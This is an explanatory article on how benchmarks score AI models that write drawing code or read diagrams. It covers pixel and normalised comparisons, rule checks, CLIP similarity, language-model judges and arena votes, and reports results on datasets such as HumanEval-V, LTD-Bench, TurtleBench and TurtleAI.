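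Counterfactual images would be most useful for benchmarks built from real software. SWE-bench Multimodal has 617 JavaScript tasks from 17 projects, with screenshots or videos of problems such as a map that displays incorrectly. Zhao and colleagues point out that a model may fix such a bug from the written issue and the project's code alone. Another group tried to avoid this problem by keeping only 133 tasks that explicitly require visual evidence.

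### Does a general test of reading pictures predict these scores?

New benchmarks for visual-input programming would be less necessary if existing benchmarks of mathematical questions about images predicted scores on it. Code-Vision compares commercial and open models that have similar scores on MathVista, one of the best known of these benchmarks. The open models scored 20 to 33 percentage points lower on Code-Vision than on MathVista. The paper describes the commercial models' scores on the two benchmarks as similar, but their Code-Vision scores ranged from 9 points lower to 28 points higher.

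The two benchmarks may differ in difficulty, so the size of these drops means little by itself. The useful finding is that models that tied on MathVista scored far apart on Code-Vision, though this could be because the open models were worse at writing code rather than at reading flowcharts.

HumanEval-V provides a better comparison, because in one of its experiments each model only described the diagram and GPT-4o wrote all the programs.

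| Model | MathVista | HumanEval-V (pass@3, code by GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 70.5% | 25.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.7% | 43.7% |
| InternVL 2.5 78B | 65.6% | 31.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57.5% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 57.3% | 11.0% |

Qwen2-VL beat Claude on MathVista but was well behind it on HumanEval-V, and Gemini and Llama were level on MathVista but 26 points apart on HumanEval-V. Differences in coding skill can't explain this, since GPT-4o wrote the code for every model. For this generation of models, scores on mathematical images poorly predicted how well a model could extract a rule from a diagram. That makes it less safe to assume that either score would predict how well a model draws.

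### No scores yet for 2026 models

These results all come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models on any of the three sets. The journal version of *HumanEval-V* (2026), which appeared online in May, covers 27 models, but its abstract still gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 36.8% as the top result. That figure is weak evidence of what current models can do, because contest scores have risen so much since 2024.

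Even the old scores need careful reading because the benchmark has changed. Zhang and colleagues reported a pass@1 of 13% for GPT-4o on an earlier version with 108 tasks, about half its score on the later set of 253.

### A drawing question rewritten to return a value

The three sets test whether a model can read a picture, but not whether it can make one. Copying a target image with drawing code requires both. One HumanEval-V task began as a Stack Overflow question about drawing a parallelogram through four given points. Zhang and colleagues replaced the parallelogram with a five-pointed star and asked for a function that checks whether a line joins two particular points. A variant uses a six-pointed star.

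If the points of the first star are numbered 1 to 5 around a circle, its lines join points two places apart, so the program only has to check whether the two numbers differ by 2 or 3. For a six-pointed star made of two triangles, it checks for a difference of 2 or 4. Ordinary tests can grade both programs, but neither has to place a point on a canvas or draw a line.

The researchers also excluded Stack Overflow questions about web pages, mobile apps and user interfaces, because these often depend on outside libraries. The rule is sensible for a benchmark about reading diagrams, but it removes many of the questions in which a programmer wanted to produce something visual.

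## How a program that draws can be scored

HumanEval-V's makers had to rewrite the Stack Overflow question about a parallelogram so that the solution returned a value. A benchmark that keeps the drawing has to judge whether the rendered image is right, and according to the third premise, the standard method of comparing output values cannot do this. Researchers have tried comparing pixels, inspecting the strokes or the source code, measuring similarity with a neural network, and asking language models or people to judge the result. Some of these methods are as mechanical as a hidden test, which weakens the premise, but they fail in different ways.

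### Comparing pixels

If a drawing is scored by the share of pixels that match the target, a blank canvas can beat a correct but shifted shape. Suppose the target is a square 100 pixels wide, outlined with a line one pixel thick on a white canvas of 400 by 400 pixels. The outline takes up 396 of the 160,000 pixels. If a program draws the same square 10 pixels further right and 10 pixels lower, the two outlines share only two pixels, so 788 pixels differ and 99.5% of the canvas matches. A program that draws nothing gets only the 396 outline pixels wrong, so 99.75% of its canvas matches.

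Counting only the pixels that are not white in at least one of the images removes the blank canvas's advantage. The two squares together cover 790 pixels and share 2, or 0.25%, while the blank canvas shares none. But the shifted square now scores about as badly as a completely wrong drawing. That is fair if the task is to put a label in the right place on a chart, but not if it is only to draw a square.

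### Normalising the drawing first

Wen and colleagues' evaluator for their turtle tasks removes such differences before comparing the drawings. It runs the model's program and the reference solution in a modified version of Python's turtle module, which records the coordinates and colour of every line and filled area. It then rescales each drawing until the longer side of its bounding box (the smallest upright rectangle that contains it) is 300 units, moves the centre to the origin, and sets every line width to 1. Finally, it renders both drawings from these adjusted records.

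The simpler of its two comparisons looks at the set P of pixels that are not white in at least one image, and calculates

d = (number of pixels in P whose colours differ) / (number of pixels in P)

The drawing passes if d is below 0.08, or below 0.05 if it has filled areas. The second limit is stricter because the many matching pixels in a large filled area can hide a mistake elsewhere. The table shows the results for the three drawings from the example.

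| The program draws | Matching share of the whole canvas | Matching share of drawn pixels | The same after normalising |
|---|---|---|---|
| The square in the right place | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The square, shifted by 10 pixels each way | 99.5% | 0.25% | 100% |
| Nothing | 99.75% | 0% | 0% |

The second comparison uses ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, to turn each normalised image into a list of 512 numbers, called an embedding. The evaluator measures the distance between the two lists and converts it to a similarity between 0 and 1. A drawing passes if the similarity is above 0.95.

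To check the evaluator, the researchers judged all 823 of GPT-4o's drawings by hand and found 79 correct. The pixel comparison accepted 74 of these and 2 of the 744 wrong drawings, so it matched the human judgments 99.1% of the time. The embedding comparison accepted 69 of the correct drawings and 6 of the wrong ones, so it matched 98.1% of the time.

These percentages overstate how reliable the evaluator is, because GPT-4o failed so often that an evaluator that rejected everything would have agreed with the human verdicts 90.4% of the time. The error rate on correct drawings is more informative, and the pixel comparison rejected about one in 16 of them. The researchers also chose the thresholds that agreed best with human judgments, apparently the same judgments used to measure agreement, so agreement could be lower on new drawings, especially from a stronger model that produces more near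 misses. The errors hardly affect GPT-4o's overall score, which is 9.2% by pixel comparison and 9.6% when counted by hand.

The third premise is therefore too strong for tasks with a target drawing. Comparing return values is useless for these tasks, but a fixed program can compare the drawings and give the same verdict every time. Programming contests already use similar programs for problems with many correct answers, such as the checker that confirms each job comes after those it depends on.

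### What normalising hides

A program that draws a square with sides of 50 units passes even when the target has sides of 100. Wen and colleagues accept this for their school exercises, but note that size and position can be essential in other tasks where a program has to reconstruct an image. The evaluator scales the whole drawing at once, which preserves its proportions, so a house with a door twice the right size relative to its walls can still fail. It discards line width, so a wheel with a thick black tyre becomes the same thin circle as a wheel without one.

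The tolerance also lets other mistakes pass. After normalising, the outline of a square has about 1,200 pixels. If the target also has a separate 90-pixel line inside the square and the program leaves it out, d is about 0.07 and the drawing passes. Likewise, leaving a 60 by 60 pixel window out of a filled 300 by 300 pixel wall changes 3,600 of 90,000 pixels, or 4%, which is within even the stricter limit.

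By contrast, the formula is too strict about colour. It counts two pixels as different unless their colours are identical, so a wall in a slightly different red differs at nearly every pixel and fails, though a person might not notice the difference. When a model offers several programs, the pixel comparison passes the answer if any one of them works, while the embedding comparison tests only the longest.

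### Checking the parts of a drawing

Another approach is to check how the model made the drawing. *DrawingBench* (Kim and Ryu, 2025) gives models a simulated drawing application with a canvas of 1,000 by 700 pixels. The model sends mouse actions without ever seeing the canvas, and software checks the actions against rules. The published weights are 20% each for using the required tools and the required colours, 15% each for the number of strokes and position, 10% each for coverage of the canvas and size, and 5% each for valid commands and valid coordinates.

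Anyone can trace a lost point to a particular rule, which is an advantage over a similarity score. But no rule checks whether the drawing looks like what the prompt asked for. In one printed example of a perfect score, the model had used the pen and the colour red, made at least one stroke, covered enough of the canvas and centred its drawing. A red scribble in the middle could meet all these requirements. Coverage is the area of the bounding box divided by the area of the canvas, so a single line between opposite corners counts as 100% coverage.

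Kim and Ryu found that models did better on "hard" tasks, such as drawing a square in each corner, than on "medium" ones, such as drawing a house. They attribute this to the hard tasks' clearer instructions. The scoring may also have contributed, because rules about position can largely determine whether there is a square in each corner but are little help in judging whether a drawing is a house. Kim and Ryu acknowledge that their rules cannot assess how good a drawing looks.

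*LLM Code Customization with Visual Results* (Reux, Acher and colleagues, 2025) introduces vTikZ, a benchmark that checks the source code of drawings in TikZ, the package used to draw the unicorn. It has 100 requests to change an existing picture, such as adding a third pair of wings to a bee. A person wrote one or more solutions to each request and marked the parts that could vary, making each solution a template. A template can allow a circle's radius to be anything from 10 to 30, accept any of several shades of red, or let a colour have any name as long as the program uses it consistently. An edit succeeds if its code fits a template. It also succeeds if it renders exactly the same image as a reference solution.

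This catches mistakes that a similarity score could miss, such as changing a bee's antennae as well as putting its wings in the right place. It fails when a model finds a valid solution that nobody anticipated. An annotator reviewed 300 of the models' edits and found that the benchmark had missed 13 of the 75 correct ones. The researchers used those 13 solutions to improve the benchmark, but their templates still cannot express that a line is optional or that two lines can come in either order.

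### Similarity scores

Similarity scores need no rules or templates. The most common comes from CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, which turns an image into a list of numbers that reflects what the image shows. If a and b are the lists for two images, their similarity is

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Two photographs of different dogs should therefore score higher than a photograph of a dog and one of a ship, even if hardly any of their pixels match.

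Luo, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *ASCIIBench*, tested whether CLIP similarity works for pictures made of text characters. They rendered pictures that models had drawn and checked whether two of the same class, such as two aircraft, had a higher CLIP similarity than two of different classes. They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen same-class pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-class pair. CLIP's AUC was about 0.55, where chance is 0.5. It rose to 0.83 when they kept only the classes whose pictures were already similar to one another on average, but they point out that such filtering is no basis for an evaluation because it keeps the easy cases.

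If a model draws an aircraft that nobody could recognise, CLIP ought not to match it with other aircraft, so the result may not be entirely CLIP's fault. Luo and colleagues blame both the drawings and CLIP's poor handling of pictures made of characters, but their experiment cannot show how much each contributed. A low CLIP score on such pictures is therefore weak evidence about whether the model drew the right thing.

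CLIP has a different weakness with web pages, because people penalise local faults heavily but such faults barely change a score for the whole image. *DOne* (2026), which presents a system that turns page designs into code, found that a rival method, DCGen, had a reasonable CLIP score but very low ratings from people. One remedy is to measure several things at once. *AesCode* (2026) reports that Design2Code, a benchmark in which models rebuild a web page from a screenshot, compares blocks, text, positions and colours as well as CLIP similarity, and gives zero to a page that does not render.

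### Language models as judges

All of these methods except the rule checks need something to compare the drawing with. A request such as "draw a cat with pointed ears, long whiskers and round eyes" has no single target, and no rule about strokes can establish that the result is a cat. The third premise is much stronger for requests like this. Benchmark makers usually use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output, to score these drawings.

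*LTD-Bench* (2025), a benchmark from Tencent's Youtu-Agent Team, compares a language model's marking of drawings with people's. At its easiest level, the model being tested draws a letter or digit by filling in squares of a grid. At the next level, it writes Python code that draws one from curves. Ten people per level, ranging from new undergraduates to laboratory engineers, marked the drawings, and GPT-4.1 marked the same ones. The table shows the share of drawings accepted by the people and by GPT-4.1.

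| Model | Grid: people | Grid: GPT-4.1 | Curves: people | Curves: GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 88% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 84% | 55.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 86% | 36.1% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 78% | 47.2% | 61.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 58% | 72% | 33.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 42% | 70% | 13.9% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32% | 60% | 16.7% | 30.6% |

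GPT-4.1 accepted more drawings than people did in all 14 comparisons. The largest difference was 19 points on curves, for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and 28 points on grids, for the two weakest models. People accepted an average of 21 of Qwen2.5-72B's 50 grid drawings and GPT-4.1 accepted 35, so GPT-4.1 must have accepted about half of those that people rejected.

The Youtu-Agent Team says that GPT-4.1, as judge, gives slightly higher scores than people do and ranks the models in the same order. The table doesn't quite support either statement. On grids, people scored DeepSeek-R1 above GPT-4o and the judge reversed them, though only a drawing or two separates these models. On curves, the judge scored GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-R1 level, while people scored them 11 points apart. The broad order of strong and weak models holds, but on grids the distance between the best and worst models shrinks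 from 50 points in people's scores to 28 in the judge's.

The wording of the question may explain some of the leniency. GPT-4.1 received the intended letter and had to say whether the drawing showed it, which invites a yes. For grids, it read rows of zeros and ones instead of seeing a picture. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini avoids giving away the answer in a personal set of tests. In one, a model writes a web page that draws a house with a chimney. Software opens the page in a browser and takes a screenshot, which a vision-language model describes without being told the task. A second model then checks whether the description mentions a house with a chimney. This should make false passes rarer, but a correct drawing fails if the description leaves out the chimney.

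On LTD-Bench's hardest level, which includes the cat, GPT-4.1 is the only judge. It scores each picture from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the object is recognisable but meets only a few of the requirements. The team did not use human judges because people's tastes differ, so nobody has checked GPT-4.1's scores at this level. The team found that GPT-4.1's scores changed from run to run even at a temperature of 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, so it had the model mark everything five times. Repeating the marking reduces random variation but does not remove a consistent bias towards leniency.

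Judges can also be too strict. Reux and colleagues showed correct TikZ edits to two models and asked whether each edit followed the instruction. Llama 3.2 Vision rejected 51 of 100, but it saw only the edited picture, and nobody can tell from one picture whether a cat has become wider. GPT-4o-mini saw the pictures before and after and still rejected 28. It also accepted 20 of 232 wrong edits, or 8.6%. If a model edits a share p of the pictures correctly, this judge would therefore report

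0.72p + 0.086(1 − p)

The formula gives 28% for a model that is right 30% of the time, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, but only 59% for one that is right 80% of the time. A judge that looks accurate on weak models can therefore badly underrate stronger ones.

More recent judges do better, though not well enough to replace people. *3DCodeBench* (2026) compares judges with people's votes on pairs of three-dimensional models generated by code. Voters could choose either model, a tie or both bad. Judges that saw the rendered models chose the same option as the voter 62.5% to 64.7% of the time, and about 73% of the time when the voter had picked a winner. Judges that read only the code agreed 51.7% to 56.9% of the time. In *WebVR* (2026), where models recreate a web page from a video of it, five design experts compared the results. Judges agreed with them 79.3% of the time from video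 alone and 76.7% from code alone, and did best with both. A judge that saw only the code could give a high score to a page that rendered blank.

A judge that agrees with people on 73% of single comparisons can still produce a sound ranking. Suppose it disagrees with them 27% of the time, whichever models are compared. A model that wins a share w of its comparisons according to people then wins a share 0.27 + 0.46w according to the judge. The order of the models stays the same, but the differences between them shrink by more than half. Consistent with this, *UI2Code^N* (2025) reports that its judge and its human annotators ranked competing page generators in the same order. The assumption fails when the judge's errors depend on the model, as GPT-4.1's did on grids, where it scored the weakest models most leniently.

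The way a judge gives marks also affects how often it agrees with people. *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation* (2026) tested two kinds of judge on 200 pairs of web pages for which a person had chosen a winner. The judge that scored each page on several qualities agreed with the person's choice 43.3% more often than the one that gave each page a single mark from 1 to 10. Part of the reason is probably that single marks often produce ties, which cannot match a person's choice of a winner.

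### Votes on rendered pages

The votes in that test came from WebDev Arena. A visitor types a request, such as a simple chess game, and two anonymous models each build it as a web application. The visitor tries both and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both bad". Arena, the company that runs the site (formerly LMArena), launched it in December 2024. Its successor, Code Arena, also lets models create and edit files in several steps. It scores functionality, usability and fidelity to the request, according to LMArena's *The Next Stage of AI Coding Evaluation Is Here*.

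Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to turn the votes into one strength rating for each language model, choosing the ratings that make all the recorded votes most likely. On the usual scale, the gap between two models' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other, by the same Elo formula that relates a contestant to a Codeforces problem. If A beat B in 60 of 100 votes and there were no other models, A's rating would be 70 points higher. If B also beat C 60% of the time, the formula would predict that A beats C 69% of the time. Chess ratings change after every game because players improve, but a released model stays the same, so Arena can fit all the votes at once.

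Arena (2026) rated Claude Fable 5 at 1654 and GLM-5.2 at 1593 in its ranking of June 19, 2026, which covered 391,241 votes on 90 models. The 61-point gap means that Claude Fable 5 would win about 59% of the votes between them, not counting ties. The ratings also carry some uncertainty. In January, the second-placed model on LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) had only 1,647 votes and could have ranked anywhere from second to fifth.

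With votes, a benchmark does not have to define which differences matter, because each voter decides. But the ratings show only how models compare with each other, not whether any of them is good enough, so a model could come first even if every model built a broken chess game. About 18% of WebDev Arena's votes were for "both bad", often because the code did not run or imported a library that did not exist.

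Ratings also depend on how the site works. When Arena required models to return their pages in a fixed data format, their ratings were between 13 and 89 points lower than when they could answer freely. For some models, this drop was larger than the gap between first and second place in June 2026. Many visitors also just clicked the sample prompts on the main screen. Removing the repeated prompts cut the votes from 103,096 to 61,473, but the order of the models hardly changed.

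### When the result looks right

A person who votes after half a minute of clicking can miss the same errors as a similarity score. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues treat visual resemblance as only the first layer of correctness. A chart can look right but contain the wrong data, and a web page can match its screenshot even if its buttons do nothing.

Suppose a program draws a bar chart of sales for ten years but swaps the labels of two years. Every bar still has the right height and colour, and only a few small digits differ from the target. A pixel comparison with a tolerance of a few per cent would pass the chart, and CLIP would probably rate the two images as nearly identical. Reading the plotted values and labels from the running program would expose the swap. That check is an ordinary comparison of values, the method that the third premise rules out.

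SVG, the text format for images made of shapes and paths, has a less obvious version of the problem. An SVG file can draw a logo as a circle and a rectangle, or as one long traced outline that looks the same. A designer can move the circle on its own only in the first file, but this difference isn't visible in a screenshot.

Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend replacing the single score with separate results for how closely a program's output resembles the target, whether the program runs, whether its text and data are correct, whether its structure is valid and editable, and whether it responds properly to the user. Testing a web page's responses means replaying actions such as clicks and window resizing, and checking the state of the page after each one. The finance application that GLM-5.3 wrote has polished pages, but it would fail such a test because its totals are fixed and would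 not change when an expense was submitted.

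## Datasets of drawing tasks and what models scored on them

The best-known tests of whether language models can draw each consist of a single request. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft prompted an early version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ. Although that version accepted only text, its code drew a crude but recognisable animal. When the researchers deleted the lines that drew the horn, GPT-4 used the remaining coordinates to put a new horn on the head, which would be hard for a model that had only memorised the code for a unicorn.

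Since October 2024, the programmer and blogger Simon Willison has tested new models by asking them for an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle. Bicycle frames are hard to draw from memory, and pelicans are the wrong shape for cycling, so there are few finished examples to copy. Many early results were loose collections of circles and lines. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, advertised the model with an animated pelican on a bicycle and a frog on a penny-farthing.

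That advertisement also shows why the test has become harder to trust. A developer who knows the request can train a model on pelicans. Willison tries other animals on other vehicles, since an excellent pelican and a poor walrus from the same model would reveal such training. Even without this problem, one picture can show only a large difference between two models, and researchers need a set of tasks to measure a small one.

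Some of these datasets describe the drawing in words, while others give the model a picture to copy. If the task is to draw a cat with pointed ears, the model has to choose every length and position, but many choices are acceptable. When copying a picture, the model has to work out the one correct set of proportions by looking at it.

### Drawing from a written description

*A Vision Check-up for Language Models* (Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) expanded the unicorn test to 3,500 requests: 1,500 arrangements of shapes, 1,000 common objects and 1,000 scenes from photo captions. GPT-4 and two versions of GPT-3.5, none of which accepted images, wrote programs in four drawing languages, including TikZ and Python's turtle. Each drawing was scored by where CLIP ranked the correct caption among all the captions in its category. These ranks correlated well with people's preferences (0.82),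 although CLIP did badly on pictures made of text characters.

The models managed to draw some quite specific scenes, such as a boy with a car-shaped birthday cake. Scores fell as the requests went from shapes to objects to scenes. The usual failures were coarse outlines, missing parts, and shapes in the wrong arrangement. Every model had trouble drawing digits, whichever language it used.

Models could do better than their first attempts showed. The researchers returned each program to the model that wrote it, said the code did not accurately represent the request, and had the model try again. The model never saw the drawing. After 20 rounds, GPT-3.5's drawings scored nearly as well as GPT-4's. They also scored better than the best of 20 separate attempts at the same request, so the gain did not come only from having more chances.

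The same models were poor at the reverse task, recognising a drawing from its code. Sharma and colleagues had people draw objects and scenes in a simple drawing program that recorded each picture as code, and the models had to pick the right label from five. GPT-4 chose correctly for about 38 of 162 objects, while guessing would have got about 32. On scenes, GPT-3.5 got 38% right and GPT-4 got 21%. Models could therefore draw things they could not recognise from someone else's code. This suggests that they relied more on knowing which parts an object has and how programs usually draw them than on working out what a set of coordinates would look like.

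Even so, the drawings contained information about how things look. The researchers trained an image-recognition network only on pictures the language models had drawn, then added one layer trained on labelled photographs. The network classified 36.2% of test photographs correctly, compared with 4.4% without the first stage of training and 55.6% when that stage used real photographs.

LTD-Bench also compares drawing with recognition. Of its 183 tasks, all given in text, 111 require a drawing and 72 require the model to name a letter or digit from a grid or from drawing code. A drawing task might require a K on a grid of five rows and four columns or a green Q made of curves, and the hardest level has 25 real-world objects.

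| Model | Drawing | Recognition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77.5% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.9% | 73.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.7% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 62.1% | 43.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 51.3% | 47.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 39.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36.6% | 15.3% |

*LTD-Bench* ranks DeepSeek-R1 first, with an average of 71.5% across the two kinds of task, but GPT-4.1-mini leads on drawing alone. GPT-4.1, a larger model from the same family, judged many of the drawings and may have favoured GPT-4.1-mini. But people also marked the drawings at the first two levels, and they accepted 65 of GPT-4.1-mini's 86 and 60 of DeepSeek-R1's.

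DeepSeek-R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which helped it much more with recognition than with drawing. LTD-Bench tested the effect more directly by comparing Llama 3.3 70B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. Recognition rose from 15.3% to 33.3%, while drawing fell from 36.6% to 33.7%. The paper suggests that the model may have been overthinking, but the drop was only about three drawings, which is too few to show any harm. Drawing may not have improved because the model must first decide where everything should go, whereas in recognition it can trace the coordinates in finished code one step at a time.

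DrawingBench reports much higher scores. Its 250 prompts range from a red circle in the centre of the canvas to an eight-by-eight checkerboard, and the model answers with mouse actions. Kim and Ryu count a score of at least 0.9 out of 1 as "perfect". Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash together had a perfect rate of 76.8% on first attempts and 92.8% including second attempts. Between attempts, the software lists the rules the model missed and can give the coordinates of the button it should have clicked.

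Kim and Ryu's most striking gain, 32.8 points on "scenes", comes from a single prompt. Their printed example of a red circle is an outline with eight corners. The scores are good evidence that models can follow explicit instructions about position without seeing the canvas, at least for short sequences. On the 20 hardest prompts, which take more than 25 actions on average, the perfect rate was only 60%, and the models misaligned grids and miscounted repetitions.

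ASCIIBench has 5,135 pictures made of text characters, in 752 classes such as aircraft and birds. Luo and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o draw five pictures for each class and scored them by CLIP similarity. That measure barely separated the classes, so the scores gave no useful ranking of the models. The results are more reliable for recognition, where models saw each picture as text, as an image, or as both, and had to choose its label from four options.

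GPT-5-mini identified 61.6% of the pictures from the text and 77.3% from the image. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4o, which scored 75.4% from the text and 77.5% from the image. Llama 3.1 8B, which accepts only text, scored 29.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Luo and colleagues name GPT-4o as the best model, with 82.2% averaged over the classes, but their table lists GPT-5-mini at 84.1% on that measure. When every picture counts equally, the two models score almost the same.

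### Steering a turtle across a grid

XLogoMiniProg falls between the two kinds of drawing task, because it describes a picture in words. Its 85 real tasks come from the lowest level of the school website XLogoOnline (Wen, Staub and Singla, 2024, *Program Synthesis Benchmark for Visual Programming in XLogoOnline Environment*). The program has to move a turtle on a small grid. Only 33 of the tasks involve drawing. Another 33 involve finding something, such as reaching a strawberry in at most six commands without entering a forbidden square, and the rest add arithmetic or logic. A simulator runs the program and checks whether the turtle has met the goal.

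GPT-4 solved 11 of the 85 tasks from the written description. GPT-4V, which also received a picture of the grid, solved 17, or 20%. Llama 3 70B solved two. The reference solutions are at most 17 commands long. GPT-3.5 followed the required format 93% of the time, but only 12% of its programs ran without an error such as the turtle hitting a wall or leaving the grid. The models had more trouble keeping track of the turtle's position and direction than writing valid code.

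The same researchers then trained small models on 87,053 generated tasks, from which they had removed any copies of the real ones. Llama 3 8B had solved none of the real tasks, and the trained version solved 54.1%. A refinement gave more weight to tasks that the model still failed. Each of N training tasks had the weight

w = (1 + β · fail) / N

where fail is 1 if the model's latest program for the task did not work and 0 if it did, and β sets how strongly to favour the failures. This raised the score to 60.2%. On a separate set of 1,000 generated tasks, the refined model scored 66.9% and GPT-4V 5.5%. That comparison flatters the trained model, because those tasks came from the same generator as its training data, but the gain on the school tasks does not have this weakness.

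### Copying a picture

A written description of the flower of dodecagons would include the number of dodecagons, twelve, and the 30-degree turn from each one to the next. A model given only the picture has to count the shapes and their sides and work out the angle. If the turtle turns 29 degrees instead of 30 at each corner, it finishes the first dodecagon about 21 units from where it began, almost half the length of a side, so the next one starts in the wrong place.

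TurtleBench has 260 black-and-white tasks and tests both ways of stating a task. In half of them the model draws a shape from scratch. In the other half it changes a given shape, for example by joining the midpoints of a rectangle's sides, and in some of these it also receives the code for the original. The table gives scores averaged over five runs, using a prompt to reason step by step.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
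|---|---|---|
| Draw from a picture | 19.2% | 9.2% |
| Draw from a description | 38.1% | 18.5% |
| Draw from both | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| Edit code, with the change described in words | 19.6% | 23.1% |
| Edit code, with the change shown in a picture | 13.8% | 11.5% |
| Draw from a picture, with renamed commands | 6.0% | 3.0% |

The first two rows cover different tasks, so the gap between them probably overstates how much harder pictures are than words. Only 27 of the 130 shapes have descriptions, because the others were too complex to describe without ambiguity, so the described shapes were probably easier. Two other comparisons are fairer. Adding a picture to the description raised GPT-4o's score by about two points, or roughly half a task out of 27. When the models had to edit code, a picture of the desired result helped less than a sentence describing the change.

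*TurtleBench* also reports a test in which the researchers renamed the turtle commands, explained each one in the prompt, and kept everything else the same. GPT-4o's score fell from 19.2% to 6.0%. The pictures had not changed, so misreading them can't account for the drop. The researchers suspect that the models relied on turtle programs they had memorised. Unfamiliar commands may also be harder to use, but a programmer who understood the drawing would score almost as well with the new names.

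Unfamiliarity with turtle graphics did not explain the low scores either. When GPT-4o could use any language, it chose Matplotlib, a Python library for charts, for half of the tasks, and its score rose only to 21.6%. On a different set of turtle drawings, LAPS, an older system that learns from drawings and their descriptions while searching for programs, solved 82%, against 32% for a language model used alone.

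### School exercises in TurtleAI

TurtleAI is the largest of the turtle sets and has the most recent results. In each of its 823 tasks, the model must copy a picture, in colour where the original has it. The set has 102 tasks from the two XLogoOnline levels for pupils in grades 3 to 6, 102 hand-drawn copies of the same pictures, and 619 generated variations that the researchers checked by hand. According to Wen and colleagues, 80 of the XLogoOnline tasks are easy and none is hard, while most of the generated tasks are of medium difficulty and 59 are hard.

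The table gives the share of tasks each model solved, judged by comparing pixels after normalising. The last row is a version of Qwen2-VL that the researchers trained.

| Model | School tasks | Hand-drawn copies | Generated tasks | All 823 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 40.2% | 8.8% | 10.2% | 13.7% |
| o4-mini | 36.3% | 28.4% | 10.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 1.0% | 7.4% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 12.7% | 5.8% | 9.2% |
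| Qwen3-VL 30B | 18.6% | 13.7% | 2.9% | 6.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 15.7% | 17.6% | 3.6% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 11.8% | 7.8% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B, after extra training | 35.3% | 6.9% | 19.1% | 19.6% |

The overall score depends mostly on the generated tasks, which make up three quarters of the set, so it is a poor measure of whether a model can do the school exercises. The first column is better for that. o4-mini leads the untrained models overall only because of its results on the hand-drawn copies. On the school and generated tasks together, it solved 102 and o3 solved 104.

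The results appeared in mid-2026, but the newest models tested, GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL, date from 2025. The other drawing datasets include no newer models, and nobody appears to have published scores for 2026 models on any of these datasets. Contest scores rose sharply between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Drawing ability may have improved as quickly, so current models might copy drawings better than the 2025 model that scored 40.2%.

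Of the six kinds of pattern, models did best on basic shapes and worst on spirals, where every step depends on the one before. But the whole set has only 13 spirals, and only one of them is among the school tasks. Patterns that combined several transformations, such as rotation and scaling, were not consistently harder than those with only one.

Wen and colleagues examined three models' failures on the school tasks by hand and assigned each failure to its main cause. GPT-4o most often misjudged how parts of the picture related to one another, such as their distances and angles, or got the overall design right but the details slightly wrong. By contrast, in 30.4% of the tasks Qwen2-VL 72B read the picture correctly but wrote a program that did not match its own description, such as code for a circle after it had identified a square. Its failed programs were also, on average, four times as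 long as the reference solutions.

A model can name every part of a pattern and still fail to copy it because one angle is a few degrees off, whereas a poor drawing of a cat from a written description often has missing or badly joined parts.

### Training on 738,126 generated drawings

Few turtle programs exist to train on, so the TurtleAI team generated its own from ten handwritten examples of simple changes, such as adding a side to a triangle, rotating a square or filling it with red. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, compared two programs, described the change that turned one into the other, and then made the same kind of change to a third program. One change it described was adding a loop that repeats a shape with changing sizes.

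Each program went through this process with 16 different pairs, which gave up to 16 new programs. Software ran them and removed nearly identical pictures. Qwen2-VL 72B graded the rest on qualities such as symmetry and clarity, and the best 70% became the starting point for the next round. The collection grew roughly ninefold each round and contained 738,126 drawings after five rounds. Another model then added a description of each picture and a step-by-step explanation of its code.

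After training on this collection, Qwen2-VL 72B solved 36 of the 102 school tasks, up from 12, and the smaller Qwen2-VL 7B solved 29, up from one. The 72B model also solved 118 of the generated tasks, up from nine, but this is weaker evidence than the gain on school tasks because the same process produced the training data, though from different starting examples. The collection is large enough that it may include near-copies of simple school exercises, such as a row of squares.

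The improvement came mostly from fewer mismatches between the model's code and what the model had seen. These mismatches fell by 23.5 points, from 30.4% of the school tasks to 6.9%, while the success rate rose by 24.5 points. Errors in reading the picture and in judging positions hardly changed. For example, both versions of the model were liable to draw a plain square when the picture showed a square with a piece cut out.

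A side experiment slightly complicates this finding. The researchers trained Pixtral 12B, another vision-language model, without the written explanations, first keeping its image-processing part fixed and then training that part too. The model solved 11 of the school tasks with the part fixed and 18 with it trained. Training the image-processing part therefore seems to help, but the team did not sort Pixtral's failures by cause, so it is unclear whether the model read the pictures any better.

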